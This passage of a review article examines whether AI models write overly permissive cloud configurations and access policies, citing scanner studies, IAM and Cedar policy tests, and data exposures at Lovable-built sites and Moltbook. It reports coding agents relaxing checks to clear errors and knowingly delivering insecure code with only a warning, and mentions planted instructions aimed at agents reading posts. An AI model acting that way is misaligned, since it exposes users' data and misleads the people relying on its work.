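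However, the insecure requests do not explain the whole gap. With those prompts removed, every configuration still has at least 2.40 times the human density under Shaw's classification and 2.48 times under Chauhan's. Even files written for protective prompts have more findings than human files, probably because a request for a private, versioned bucket covers only two of the many things a scanner checks, and the model leaves out the rest. The kinds of prompt also differ in cloud provider, file format and complexity, so the differences between rows may not come from the wording.

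### How much of the gap concerns access

Networking and identity management, the two categories where most opened access would appear, account for 7,403 of the findings in generated files, or 19%. Not all of these involve opened access, since the networking category also includes firewalls that lack logging or protection against deletion. The category also counts repeats. In one complex AWS file from Claude Opus 4.6, KICS reported remote-desktop access from any address at least ten times. Some other rules about network access fall into the large group without a category.

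Scanner rules tend to check for missing protections. *IaC-Guard-V* (Chauhan, 2026), a study of how well models repair faulty configurations, scanned the Terraform files that Checkov's developers use to test their AWS rules. Missing encryption accounted for 29% of the violations and public exposure for 4%. The total for opened access is higher than 4%, because Chauhan counts over-permissive access and weak network rules separately. Even so, scanners will quickly report many findings for a model that omits encryption settings.

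Shaw sorts only the generated findings into categories, so it gives no direct human figure for network and identity settings. A rough calculation suggests that the gap extends to these settings. If generated files have 3.5 times the density of findings in human files, and 19% of the generated findings concern networks or identity, then the density of those findings is about two thirds of the total human density. Models would match or beat humans on these settings only if network and identity problems made up at least two thirds of human findings, which seems unlikely. But the calculation relies on the same miscounted resources and includes all the prompts that asked for open ports, so it can't be used to estimate how often a model opens access nobody requested.

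### Who wrote the human templates

The 634 templates come from AWS's public sample CloudFormation templates and two public sets built for evaluating models. One of those two sets, *IaC-Eval*, also supplied the requests for two of the tests described earlier. None of the three collections is a sample of what companies run in production.

This could bias the comparison in either direction. AWS's staff may be more careful than an ordinary team working to a deadline, which would make models look worse than they are relative to typical practice. But an example meant to teach one feature often omits logging, backups and encryption, which would make human engineers look worse. Shaw says he doesn't know which effect is stronger.

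Some of the human-written files also don't work. *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025) reports that only 59% of the reference scripts in IaC-Eval passed Terraform's planning step, which works out what a script would create. A script can fail this step for reasons unrelated to security, such as an outdated setting, but files that can't be deployed as written are a questionable standard for what engineers do.

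Shaw also argues that models generate too much infrastructure. Their files declare an average of 13 to 36 resources, depending on the model, while human files declare about five. But the models and humans had different tasks, and 40 of the models' tasks call for large systems, so the tasks could explain the difference. Hase and colleagues provide better evidence because they compared generated files with IaC-Eval's reference scripts for the same requests. They found that some newer models' resources overlapped less with the references than those of older models such as GPT-4o mini, and they suggest that newer models add types of resources that the references leave out. Each added resource gives the model more settings to choose.

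### Reasoning before writing

Giving a model time to think might lead it to choose narrower settings. Shaw ran Claude Opus 4.6 normally, with an added instruction to reason step by step, and with extended thinking, a mode in which the model works through a problem before answering. On the 60 simple tasks, extended thinking lowered finding density by 13.2% compared with normal use. The step-by-step instruction lowered it by 1.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Finding density was 12.0% lower with extended thinking than with the step-by-step instruction.

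Extended thinking produced reductions of similar size on the complex tasks, but with about 31 usable pairs of files, these could have been due to chance. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5 had 10.2% fewer findings per resource on simple tasks and 2.0% more on complex ones, but neither change was statistically significant.

Thinking may not have caused the improvement. Claude's median extended thinking on a simple task was 29 tokens, a sentence or two, before an answer of nearly 900 tokens. Anthropic also requires a temperature of 1.0 in this mode, while Shaw used 0.2 for the other two modes, so the added randomness may account for some of the difference. The effect of the step-by-step instruction also depends on the statistical method. In a separate regression in the same paper, which adjusts for the number of resources, the result with that instruction is 27% below normal use. In any case,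 a 13% reduction would lower a ratio of 3.5 only to about 3.0.

### Valid files and insecure files

Shaw found no support for the idea that the models that write the most usable files also write the least secure ones, as might happen if broad settings help a file work. Across configurations, the correlation between the share of valid files and finding density was 0.158 (p = 0.625).

The test could have detected only a strong relationship. With 12 configurations, a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant, and the leading models were nearly tied, with 27% to 35% of their files valid. A file also counts as valid if it follows the provider's format, even if its policy is too narrow for the application, and that error appears after deployment. The result therefore doesn't show whether broader settings make a system more likely to run.

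### Changes to real projects

*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) compares coding agents with working engineers rather than with sample templates. It covers 349,156 pull requests (proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or refuse) to infrastructure files on GitHub between January 2025 and May 2026. The paper separates changes made by humans, automatic update bots and coding agents. It classes an agent's change as disclosed if an agent's account opened the pull request or the description named the agent, and as silent if only the individual commits carried an agent's signature.

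A language model labelled 231,151 of these pull requests, and the researchers corrected the totals using a human audit of a sample. One label recorded whether a change broadened permissions, judged by the access it actually granted. It applied to 9.8% of human changes, 14.2% of silent agent changes and 9.5% of disclosed agent changes. The higher figure for silent agents could be due to labelling and sampling error, so Barrak and colleagues don't treat it as an established difference.

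The size of the changes could also explain the difference. The median silent agent change touched 302 lines and the median human change 71, so agents had more chances to alter a permission. Broadening a permission is also often correct. Agents did it in 24.1% of the changes that added resources to an existing module but in only 10.4% of those that adjusted existing settings, which is consistent with new resources needing new access. The label doesn't record whether the access exceeded what the task required.

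Agents also proposed changes meant to reduce a security risk more often than humans did. These made up 8.8% of changes from silent agents and 10.3% from disclosed agents, compared with 5.4% from humans. These differences are also uncertain, but they are some evidence against agents being more permissive in general. Maintainers seem to treat broader permissions the same way whether an agent or a human proposes them. Within the same project, they accepted such changes from silent agents 1.6 percentage points less often than from humans, a difference that could be chance.

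A more tightly controlled part of the study compares 2,645 pairs of AWS changes, one by an agent and one by a human, from the same project and usually about a week apart. The agent's change introduced a fault in 10.4% of pairs and the human's in 10.3%. The faults concern waste and maintainability, such as oversized machines or Terraform records kept outside shared storage, so the result is not direct evidence about access. Both changes in a pair introduced a fault 3.4 times as often as chance would predict, which suggests that a project's conventions matter more than who writes the code.

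The same could be true of access settings. The models in Shaw's study worked from a single request with no surrounding project, whereas agents on GitHub can copy the rules already in the repository, whether narrow or broad. Developers also direct and edit what agents submit, and some of the changes attributed to humans probably contain undetected agent code. Models working alone could therefore still default to permissive settings, even though there is no clear difference between agents and humans on GitHub.

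### Comparisons on the same task

Other human baselines are narrower. Rashidi's comparison with Stack Overflow covers cross-origin settings but includes few model answers. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025), a large comparison of application code, found more high-severity vulnerabilities in the generated programs, but that result mostly concerns coding flaws, not configuration. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), which compares Python, Java and C programs, notes that most security benchmarks have no matched human code.

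Tests of infrastructure files also lack a human comparison. *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?* (2026) gave ChatGPT and Gemini scenarios chosen because they tend to produce insecure settings, and each wrote fully secure code in 7% of them. ChatGPT gave no warning in 75% of the scenarios, and Gemini in 56%, when its code was insecure. Without human answers to the same scenarios, the results don't show whether an engineer would have done better.

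Flood and Vargas et al. both used prompts without security wording, but neither study had engineers do the same tasks. Shaw's study includes human-written files but few function-only prompts. So none of the three directly measures whether models choose broader settings than people when a request leaves the choice open.

Such a test could build on IaC-Eval, which has requests and reference scripts for the same tasks. Hase and colleagues have already generated and scanned files for every request. Someone would first have to remove the requests that specify a security setting and repair the reference scripts that no longer work. They could then scan the reference scripts, counting open network rules and wildcards separately from missing safeguards, and compare the results with those for the generated files.

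## Do models grant too many permissions when they write access policies?

Access policies provide the strongest evidence against the idea that models are generally too permissive. In an AWS test on ten small applications, a model's policies allowed on average 1.4 to 1.5 times as many actions as the smallest policy that worked, while the best selection of AWS's ready-made policies allowed 51 times as many. Many of the model's policies were too narrow for the application to run. Models do worse on larger programs and when they have to turn written requirements into a policy.

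### Ten small applications

Filieri and colleagues used ten AI-generated applications, each in Python, Java, Go and TypeScript. Each application creates AWS resources and then uses them, so a missing permission causes a visible failure. They gave the source code to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with the request "Generate an identity-based AWS IAM Policy which allows me to execute this application." (An identity-based policy is attached to a person or program, not to a resource.) They asked for a working policy and not for least privilege, to avoid making the task harder, so the actions the model chose are good evidence of its default.

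The prompt came in three versions. The first gave no guidance on resources. The second told the model to fill in every placeholder and, "if you don't know what to put, use the wildcard *". The third told it to always write `*` in the resource field. The researchers also ran each version with unrelated project files added, to imitate a coding agent that has read other parts of a project. Each percentage below is the share of 200 policies that were sufficient to run the application.

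| Guidance on resources | Source code only | With unrelated files |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 19% |
| `*` if the name is unknown | 90% | 83% |
| Always `*` | 90% | 88% |

Without guidance, only 50 of the 200 policies written from source code alone were sufficient, and 20 of those were for a single application. Some of the others referred to a resource whose name the model could not have known. One limited access to `arn:aws:s3:::${BucketName}/data/*`, which is one folder in one bucket, and left the bucket's name as a placeholder. A developer could fix this policy by filling in the name, so the 25% success rate understates how useful the policies were. The placeholder also suggests that the model was trying to grant much narrower access than `*` without being asked to. Allowing wildcards raised the success rate to 90%, so training that rewards only a working result might favour wildcards.

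When the model was given only the source code and could use wildcards, all its failures came from one application. That application needs `kms:GenerateDataKey`, the same hidden permission that the upload function needs. Across all versions of the prompt, the model wrote 120 policies for this application, and only one of them included the permission.

Other policies included the right actions but added a restriction that blocked them. One allowed an encryption key to be used only under a made-up name. Another relied on `redshift-data:DbName`, a condition that doesn't exist in AWS.

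### How close the policies came to the minimum

The overpermissioning factor of 1.4 to 1.5 is the average across all the prompts, with and without the unrelated files. The policies included about 97% of the actions the applications needed, but about 30% of the actions they allowed were unnecessary.

The researchers all work for AWS, whose IAM Policy Autopilot competes with the model. Their interest in the tool doesn't easily explain the model's low factor, because the model came closer to the minimum than the tool did. The tool's factor averaged 2.2 in three of the languages and 4.4 in Python. That interest could have affected the success rates more, through the choice of prompts and the decision to give the model one attempt, when a coding agent could run the application, read the permission error and correct the policy.

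The figure of 51 for ready-made policies is a best case, because Filieri and colleagues calculated which combination would cover the necessary actions with the fewest extra ones. A developer choosing policies by name would probably do worse. The model's policies are a large improvement on that common shortcut.

The test has two other limits. It covers one model, and its applications are small and use no services launched after the model's training.

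### One policy worked by hand

Take the upload function again, with its minimal policy of `s3:PutObject` and `kms:GenerateDataKey`, and suppose a model writes this policy instead:

```
Allow  s3:PutObject, s3:GetObject, s3:DeleteObject
       on  every object in the bucket "team-uploads"
```

The policy allows three actions and the minimum is two, so the factor is 3 divided by 2, or 1.5. That is close to the model's average in the AWS test, yet the policy is wrong in both directions. It is too broad because an attacker who took over the function could read and delete earlier uploads. It is too narrow because it lacks the encryption permission, so every upload fails. A few changes to the policy give these results:

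| Actions allowed | Resource | Factor | Do uploads work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `PutObject` | The right bucket | 0.5 | No |
| `PutObject`, `GetObject`, `DeleteObject` | The right bucket | 1.5 | No |
| The same three and `GenerateDataKey` | The right bucket and key | 2.0 | Yes |
| `PutObject`, `GenerateDataKey` | The right bucket and key | 1.0 | Yes |
| `PutObject`, `GenerateDataKey` | `*` | 1.0 | Yes |
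| `PutObject`, `GenerateDataKey` | An unfilled placeholder | 1.0 | No |

Adding the missing permission makes the three-action policy work but raises its factor from 1.5 to 2.0. Including policies that lack necessary permissions in an average therefore makes a model look slightly stricter than it is. The effect is probably small in the AWS test, because the policies lacked only about 3% of the necessary actions.

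A bigger problem is that three of these policies have a factor of 1.0 but very different consequences. With `*` as the resource, the function could overwrite files in every bucket in the account. Filieri and colleagues left resources out of the factor because, unlike actions, they have no fixed total to count. The factor therefore can't show how much access the model granted when the prompt told it to use wildcards. A policy that allows a few unneeded actions on one bucket may be safer than one with a perfect factor that covers every bucket.

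### Twelve parts of a working chatbot

Filieri and colleagues also tested policies on an open-source chatbot running in AWS. For each of 12 components in turn, they replaced the developers' policy with a generated one, ran a set of typical tasks and looked for permission errors. The same model wrote five policies per component under each of two prompts, one with no guidance on resources and the other allowing wildcards for unknown names.

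Finding the minimal policy would have required redeploying the chatbot many times, so the comparison uses the AWS tool's own policies as the reference. The model's figures below are medians across its five attempts.

| Component | AWS tool | Developers | Model, no guidance | Model, wildcards allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model requests | 70 | 339 | 212 | 211 |
| Database workspace creation | 60 | 22 | 12 | 186 |
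| Web crawler | 61 | 84 | 17 | 188 |
| Main API | 83 | 104 | 34 | 40 |
| Other eight together | 312 | 388 | 145 | 189 |
| **Total actions** | 586 | 937 | 420 | 814 |
| **Relative to the tool** | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

Without guidance, the model's policies worked in only 20 of 60 trials, so the 0.7 doesn't show that it found a better policy. Most of the failures occurred because the model left placeholders such as `${AWS::Region}` in resource names, which IAM rejected. With wildcards allowed, its policies worked in 56 of 60 trials. The tool's policies worked for 11 of the 12 components, but they include permissions for shared code that some components never run. A ratio of 1.4 to the tool's policies is therefore a larger excess than a ratio of 1.4 to the minimum.

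The four failures under the wildcard prompt were all in the main API. The model had correctly worked out that this component reads a stored setting, which the AWS tool had missed. In the paper's example, the model made a reasonable guess at the setting's name and allowed access only to names containing "ConfigParameter", but the deployed setting's name began with `CFN-SharedConfig`, so the policy was too narrow.

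The wildcard prompt also produced some very broad policies, and three components make up 585 of the 814 actions. Filieri and colleagues attribute the high total to service-wide wildcards such as `bedrock-agentcore:*`, which expands to 148 actions. One such wildcard would account for most of the actions in each of the three components. The web crawler's median rose from 17 actions to 188 when the prompt allowed wildcards for unknown names, so the model may have applied the advice about resources to actions too. But the model also allowed 212 actions for language-model requests without that advice. A model can use a wildcard without having learned every action's name, which might matter most for new services, but the study didn't test this.

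Even so, the wildcard prompt led to 13% fewer actions in total than the developers' policies, and to fewer in nine of the 12 components. The researchers' tasks may not have exercised everything the developers' policies were for. The developers had also named specific resources in the policies they wrote themselves, whereas the prompt invited the model to use `*`. The model may therefore have allowed fewer actions on more resources. (Filieri and colleagues describe their tool's policies as about 60% smaller than the developers', but their counts make them 37% smaller. The developers' total is 60% larger than the tool's.)

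### What developers grant in practice

Developers grant their applications far more permissions than the applications need. In *Permissions on the Loose*, Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) analysed 789 serverless applications from GitHub, which are built from small functions that AWS runs on demand. They traced each function's calls to AWS, worked out which permissions those calls require and compared them with the permissions in the policy. The median application had nine permissions and needed one.

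The average is much worse, at 683 permissions granted and 2.4 needed, because of wildcards. The 184 applications with a wildcard in their actions account for about 98% of all permissions granted. Ten of them allow every action in AWS. Most of the rest have a wildcard for a whole service, as the model's chatbot policies did. Resource wildcards are even more common, and 45% of all applications use a plain `*` as a resource at least once.

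Functions also get excess permissions because 89% of the applications have only a single policy shared by all their functions. In one task management application, each of the five functions needs one database permission, but the shared policy gives each of them six, so the function that lists tasks can also delete them. In the AWS tests, the model wrote a separate policy for each program or component, so it could not make this mistake.

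The human figures are also uncertain. The analysis can't follow calls that pass through some third-party libraries, so it sometimes flags a necessary permission as surplus. Yeboah-Duako and Datta count 47.7% of the applications as overprivileged, but that may be too low because it leaves out about 75 of the applications with action wildcards, and hardly any function needs every action in a service. They collected the applications in October 2025, so models may have written some of the policies.

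Totals that include wildcards also depend on the list of actions used to expand them. Yeboah-Duako and Datta count `s3:*` as 106 actions in one passage and 229 in another. If the upload function's policy allowed `s3:*` and the encryption permission, its factor would be 53.5 using the first count and 115 using the second. The median, nine permissions, is a safer summary than the average, 683.

*Evaluating Automated IAM Policy Generation for Serverless Cloud Applications*, a student project by Sherman at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, compared policies that models and developers wrote for the same applications. It measured the excess permissions in both sets. The abstract describes trade-offs between security and function but gives no figures, so it doesn't show which set was broader.

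### Kubernetes roles and database grants

In Kubernetes, a role lists the operations that an account may perform. In *KubeGuard*, Sgan Cohen, Malul and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write roles from logs of what each program had done. The roles got a perfect F1 score of 1.00, meaning that no permissions were missing or surplus. Because the logs already listed the operations the programs used, this result shows that a model can write a narrow role when it has that information. It is little evidence of what the model would choose from the program's code alone.

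The AWS method of comparing a policy with the smallest one that works should also apply to roles and database grants, which specify what an account may do with a table. PostgreSQL's row-level rules would need a different test, because a rule that is too narrow causes no error.

### Policies that are valid but wrong

Organisations often base an access policy on a written rule about who may do what, rather than on a program's code. The request then specifies the access, so a policy that allows too much is a mistake in following instructions and only indirect evidence that the model defaults to permissive configurations.

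In SecurityWeek's *Silent Drift*, Vatsal Gupta, a security engineer at Apple, describes generated policies that compile and look correct but grant the wrong access. A model may leave out a condition, so that a rule meant for one region applies everywhere. It may also write an exception without the restriction it belongs to, or make access permanent when it should expire or need approval. Gupta also mentions policies that confuse one action with another or rely on attributes the system doesn't have. Most of these mistakes broaden access, but the interview doesn't include counts.

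On the face of it, Gupta's own measurements suggest the opposite, that model-written policies are more often too narrow than too broad. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model to turn sentences into policies in Rego, a widely used policy language. Of the 371 policies that compiled, 98.9% passed the test with a request they should refuse, but only 82.2% passed the test with a request they should allow.

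However, this is weak evidence of strictness. The system builds every policy to deny access by default, and a policy that refused everything would pass all the refusal tests. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy mostly blame faulty tests for the lower figure. The tests also came from the same extracted details as the policies. If the model overlooked a region limit in the original sentence, both the policy and its tests could omit the limit, and the policy would still pass. The policies could therefore have a high refusal rate and still contain the mistakes Gupta describes.

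*Exploring Large Language Models for Access Control Policy Synthesis and Summarization* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) reports an earlier experiment that removed much of the ambiguity from the requirements by having models describe 580 AWS policies in words and then rebuild each policy from its description. The best reasoning model produced an equivalent policy 93.7% of the time, compared with 45.8% for the best model without reasoning. The paper's example of a subtle error is a policy that opens everything matching `project-*` when the requirement covers only `project-data/*`, which the overpermissioning factor would not detect.

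Newer models still make many mistakes when the rules interact. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, tested models on 375 requirements for policies in Cedar, a policy language from AWS. Because software can prove what a Cedar policy allows across all possible requests, the researchers could check whether each policy stayed within an upper limit on access and allowed everything it had to. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote valid Cedar at least 97% of the time, but only 34% and 31% of their policies, respectively, passed every check.

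One requirement in the study lets finance managers issue payments only during business hours, and only for approved invoices unless they are on the company network. A natural but wrong policy, in outline, is:

```
Allow  issue payment  if  business hours  and  invoice approved
Allow  issue payment  if  on the company network
```

The second line lets managers on the company network issue payments at midnight, but the network exception was supposed to remove only the need for an approved invoice. Deleting that line would make the policy too narrow, because managers on the network could no longer pay unapproved invoices during business hours. The correct condition is "business hours and (invoice approved or on the company network)".

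A policy failed if it was too broad or too narrow on any check, so the low scores don't mean that two thirds of the policies were too permissive. Both models passed about 70% of the individual checks. A language model also helped create the requirements and checks, so some failures may come from different readings of an ambiguous sentence.

*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that models' mistakes tend to grant too much access. When OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna wrote Cedar policies directly for 200 requirements, 66% matched a reference policy exactly. The share rose to 89% when the same model was used in a system that breaks the requirements into small conditions, has a reviewer approve them and checks the finished policy against them. Nineteen of the policies that passed the system's own checks still differed from the reference because the system had misread a requirement.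 Sixteen of these were too broad, two were too narrow and one was both.

A Cedar policy can also be too broad because of the definitions it relies on, which set the kinds of users, resources and actions it can mention. Suppose only members of a musician's band should be able to download an album. If the definitions include just a general "band member" role, the policy can't distinguish between bands, so members of any band can download it. GPT-6-Luna, working unaided from the requirements for a medical records system, defined generic resources and broad actions. Its definitions could express 189 of 208 test requests, but its policy decided only 51 of them correctly. These errors may include wrongful refusals as well as wrongful grants. In a small study that included this system, readers criticised the unaided model's policies for broad permissions and for lacking the details needed to enforce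 limits.

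## What protections are missing from deployed applications built with AI?

Deployed applications built with AI most often lack a check on who may read or change data. Usually the AI seems to have omitted the check rather than written a permissive setting. In the best-known incidents, the database platform's default then left the data open.

### Two hundred applications already online

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) studies applications made by vibe coding, in which a person describes an application in plain language and an agent writes nearly all of it. GitHub has no label for such projects, so the researchers searched for traces of two popular tools. Anthropic's Claude Code leaves a `.claude` folder, and Lovable, a service that turns a description into a working website, puts its name in the page's header. They found 74,800 projects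 and kept 38,078 after removing trivial, oversized and unfinished ones.

To count as vibe-coded, a project had to begin with a commit (a saved change) signed by an AI tool, and such commits had to make up at least 90% of all commits and 90% of all lines. That left 9,041 applications. Authorship is therefore inferred from signatures, so if someone edits a file by hand and has Claude Code commit it, the edit counts as AI work. The threshold also excludes projects in which a person rewrote much of the code, which may be more carefully built.

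Of the 9,041 applications, 984 were web applications with a working public site, and Deng and colleagues randomly sampled 200 of them. Two coding agents each audited every sampled application with two sets of security instructions, producing 11,150 reports. The researchers merged duplicates and dropped flaws that a human had introduced, which left 2,125 candidate flaws. Another agent then tried harmless versions of the attacks on the live sites, which cut the list to 1,287. Two of the researchers separately checked each remaining candidate and kept it only if both judged it exploitable.

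The 1,186 flaws that remained are much stronger evidence of danger than scanner findings. Of the 200 applications, 182 (91.0%) had at least one of these flaws, and the median among those 182 was six. The researchers rated about two thirds of the flaws high or critical. They probably didn't miss many, since two outside experts audited 20 of the projects and found nothing new.

### Few of the flaws are settings

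| Category | Flaws | Share of all flaws | Applications affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken access control | 339 | 28.6% | 64.0% |
| Injection | 199 | 16.8% | 54.0% |
| Authentication failures | 176 | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| Cryptographic failures | 112 | 9.4% | 36.5% |
| Security misconfiguration | 108 | 9.1% | 36.5% |
| Five other categories | 252 | 21.2% | 6.0% to 28.5% each |

Deng and colleagues also recorded where each flaw was, with 625 in server code, 426 in browser code and 135 in configuration. Some misconfigurations are in program code, and some configuration files contain other kinds of flaw. In total, 223 flaws (19%) are either misconfigurations or in configuration files, or both. Fewer than 223 are permissive settings, because 63 of the 135 configuration flaws are supply-chain problems, such as secret files published with the code.

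The study classified only one of the 339 access-control flaws as a configuration flaw. Missing row-level rules are a well-known fault in applications of this kind, so the study may have counted them as server-code flaws. If so, configuration flaws make up a larger share of the total than the table shows.

Most access-control flaws are missing or incomplete checks in the server code. In one application, the agent wrote a check for a valid key and applied it to a new group of requests, but left 11 older request handlers without it. Another application let anyone sign in with just a registered email address. Its code contained a comment that the password check would come later.

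The researchers also read each project's code, comments and history to work out how each flaw arose. They attributed 658 flaws (55.5%) to security requirements that the request probably never mentioned, such as checking permissions on the server. In another 160, the agent did not extend a protection to the whole project or did not finish temporary code. In 274, it put a working result ahead of security, for example by choosing a weak design for a demonstration or relaxing a check to clear an error. Omissions, which make up the first two groups, therefore outnumber weaknesses the agent introduced by about three to one, although the omissions include ordinary coding flaws, such as displaying text on a page without making it safe first.

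These explanations are less certain than the flaws themselves, because the researchers did not have the conversations between users and agents. They attributed only nine flaws to insecure instructions. In one of the nine, a guide for the agent told it to hide a secret key with a Caesar cipher, which shifts each character by a fixed amount. The researchers could identify such instructions only if the project's files still contained them, so users may have asked for more of the weak designs than the count shows.

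### Giving an agent the same task again

Deng and colleagues then tested whether an agent would introduce the flaws again. For 70 of the flaws, they restored the project to its state before the flaw appeared and asked an agent for the same feature. The baseline used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and a short request in a non-expert's words. Each other condition changed one thing from the baseline, and they ran every condition three times per flaw.

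| Change from the baseline | Runs in which the flaw returned |
|---|---|
| None | 25.7% |
| Request adds "ready for production" | 11.0% |
| Agent has extra security instructions | 11.9% |
| Request adds "write well-structured code" | 22.9% |
| Request adds "review your changes" | 23.8% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 26.2% |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 39.5% |
| Request gives detailed technical instructions | 45.7% |

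The flaw did not return in about three quarters of the baseline runs. Many of the flaws may therefore have been one-off mistakes, though GPT-5.6 Terra may also be more careful than the models that wrote the original code. The rates measure only whether a particular flaw returned, so a run without it could still have introduced others.

The phrase "ready for production" more than halved the rate, though it doesn't mention security. It isn't a general remedy, since Shaw asked every benchmarked model for production-ready code and still got many findings. Detailed instructions raised the rate. Deng and colleagues think the agent followed them more literally and used less of its own judgement about security. With only 70 flaws, differences of two or three percentage points mean little.

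In 90 of the 434 runs that reintroduced a flaw, the agent acknowledged the risk and delivered the insecure code anyway, often with a warning or a comment instead of a fix.

### How a browser can read a whole database

In a conventional web application, the browser sends requests to a program on the company's server, and only that program can reach the database. In many applications built with Lovable, the browser instead sends requests directly to the web interface that Supabase generates for the database, so the database itself has to control what each visitor can see.

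Suppose the upload service from the first section works this way and keeps its records in a table called `uploads`. A stranger can read the whole table as follows:

1. The stranger opens the site. The browser downloads the page's code, which contains the database's address and a public key.
2. The stranger signs up for an account, and the page requests that account's uploads. The browser's developer tools show the request, including the filter that limits it to one user.
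3. The stranger copies the request, removes the filter and sends it again.
4. The database checks whether the sender's role (signed-out visitor or signed-in user) has a grant, which is permission to use the table at all. Supabase used to give both roles this grant automatically, for reading, adding, changing and deleting rows.
5. The database looks for row-level rules. If row-level security is off, no rule applies, and every row comes back.

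The two requests differ only in the filter:

```
Normal request:   /rest/v1/uploads?select=*&user_id=eq.1042
Altered request:  /rest/v1/uploads?select=*
```

The filter gives no protection because the browser supplies it, and the stranger controls the browser. The public key isn't the fault either. It identifies the project, much as an address does, and Supabase designed it to be visible. What the altered request returns depends on the grant and the rule:

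| Grant on the table | Row-level security | Rule for reading | Rows returned to the stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | On or off | Any | None, with a permission error |
| Yes | Off | None applies | All |
| Yes | On | None written | None |
| Yes | On | `user_id` matches the signed-in user | The stranger's own |
| Yes | On | `true` | All |

Turning off row-level security exposes the same rows as a rule whose condition is `true`, but only turning it off counts as a missing protection, since the rule opens access. Even a good rule may not be enough, because it applies to whole rows. If a table stores public usernames next to private payment details, a rule that lets everyone read the usernames also lets them read the payment details. *CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) therefore recommends keeping them in separate tables.

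### Sites built with Lovable

Matt Palmer worked for Replit, a competitor of Lovable. On March 20, 2025, he was looking at Linkable, a site built with Lovable that turned LinkedIn profiles into websites. By changing one request, he could read the site's whole table of users, including about 500 email addresses. *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) describes how he and a colleague then checked 1,645 projects in Lovable's public showcase. Their script opened each home page, recorded its requests and altered them to try to retrieve everything.

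The script found 303 addresses that gave out data in 170 of the projects (10.3%). It never signed in or looked beyond the home page, so it may have missed many others. But the count covers more than missing row-level rules, since three of the six example addresses Palmer published belong to functions that return a key or token, not to tables.

Two months later, Linkable had row-level rules that seemed to work for signed-in users. But when Palmer removed the sign-in token from a request, he could read and write everything, and he added a record marked as paid. A Lovable employee maintained the site, so the company's own staff, as well as inexperienced customers, got these rules wrong.

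In many cases, the database platform supplied the open setting. Supabase turned on row-level security for tables created in its dashboard, but not for tables created with SQL, the database's command language, which outside tools normally use. Lovable built applications that depended entirely on row-level security rules but didn't ensure that the rules were in place. The model either left the rules out or wrote ones that were too broad. Palmer published no generated database files, so we don't know how often each happened or how much Lovable's own instructions to the model contributed.

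Users also played a part. In his first email to Lovable, Palmer suggested that many of them connected a Supabase database without understanding row-level rules. Lovable disputes the flaw, saying that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data, according to NIST's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), the entry in the US government's catalogue of software flaws. That may make customers liable, but those who never saw the setting did not choose it.

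Lovable added a security scan in April 2025. Palmer objected that it checked only whether a table had any rule, so a table with the rule `true` would pass. Lovable's *Secure Vibe Coding* (2025), published that June, acknowledged that some incorrect database settings slipped through and introduced an AI reviewer to look for them. It also said that Lovable was blocking about 1,200 private keys a day from being put directly into code, some of them at users' request.

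According to Lovable's documentation, the current checks run automatically before a user publishes and flag a rule that gives everyone access. The user can usually publish anyway. An administrator can block publication while critical problems remain, but this block is on by default only for new workspaces on the Enterprise plan.

Publicly readable data was still common after these changes. KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026) reports on a study by the security firm Crissy Field and the newspaper *Handelsblatt*, which found 159,041 Lovable projects in a web archive covering December 2025 to September 2026. Of the 34,545 that used Supabase, 24,664 (71%) sent database entries to a visitor who had not signed in. Much of this data may be public on purpose, such as product lists and blog posts. In 7,403 projects (21%), the entries contained email addresses. That is a better sign of a fault, although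 some could be contact addresses. One forum exposed more than 80,000 profiles.

### Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network on which AI agents post and comment. Its founder wrote publicly, "I didn't write a single line of code", and said AI had built the site from a technical plan. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report from the security company Wiz, describes how the company's researchers looked through the site's code and found the address and public key of its Supabase database within minutes. When they requested the table of agents, the database returned it, including the secret keys that controlled the agents' accounts.

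The database exposed 1.5 million such keys, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations. Some of the conversations contained users' keys for OpenAI's services. Anyone could also edit any post, so an attacker could have planted instructions for the thousands of agents that read the posts.

Moltbook repaired its database in stages over just under three hours on the night of January 31, 2026. It first closed three tables, then four more. Wiz then found that strangers could still change posts. After Moltbook blocked that, Wiz found more open tables, including one with 29,631 email addresses. Row-level security is set separately for each table, so closing the most sensitive tables did not protect the others.

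Wiz traced the exposure to a single Supabase setting and described the row-level rules as missing. The tables were therefore probably open by default, and the AI that wrote the site didn't change the setting. Nobody has published the founder's prompts or named the model, so it is unclear whether the model's output ever included a warning about the setting. The founder published the site without closing the tables, but may not have known they were open.

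In other cases, the application builder itself chose the open default. *AI批量造App，也在批量埋雷* (wiwi, 2026) reports that the Israeli security company RedAccess found about 380,000 publicly accessible applications and files on services such as Lovable, Replit and Netlify. About 5,000 contained sensitive company information, including medical and financial records. RedAccess's chief executive said that the applications' privacy settings made them public by default. Even perfect access rules written by a model might not prevent this kind of exposure if an internal tool was meant to be open to anyone who could load the page.

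### What the database platform changed

In 2025, Supabase began emailing owners about tables without row-level security and added an option that turns the protection on for every new table, however someone creates it (Supabase, 2026). Owners have to switch the option on, so the option does little for people who don't know about the problem.

Supabase's *Breaking Change* (2026), dated five days before Wiz contacted Moltbook, announced that new projects would no longer include GraphQL by default. GraphQL is a second web interface to the database, and Wiz used it to map Moltbook's tables.

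The most important change, described in the first section, is that new tables no longer receive the automatic grant. It reached existing projects on October 30, 2026, according to *Security monitoring for AI-built apps*, a page from Abbi Labs, a company that scans such applications. Existing tables keep their grants, so a table that was open in 2025 stays open until its owner closes it.

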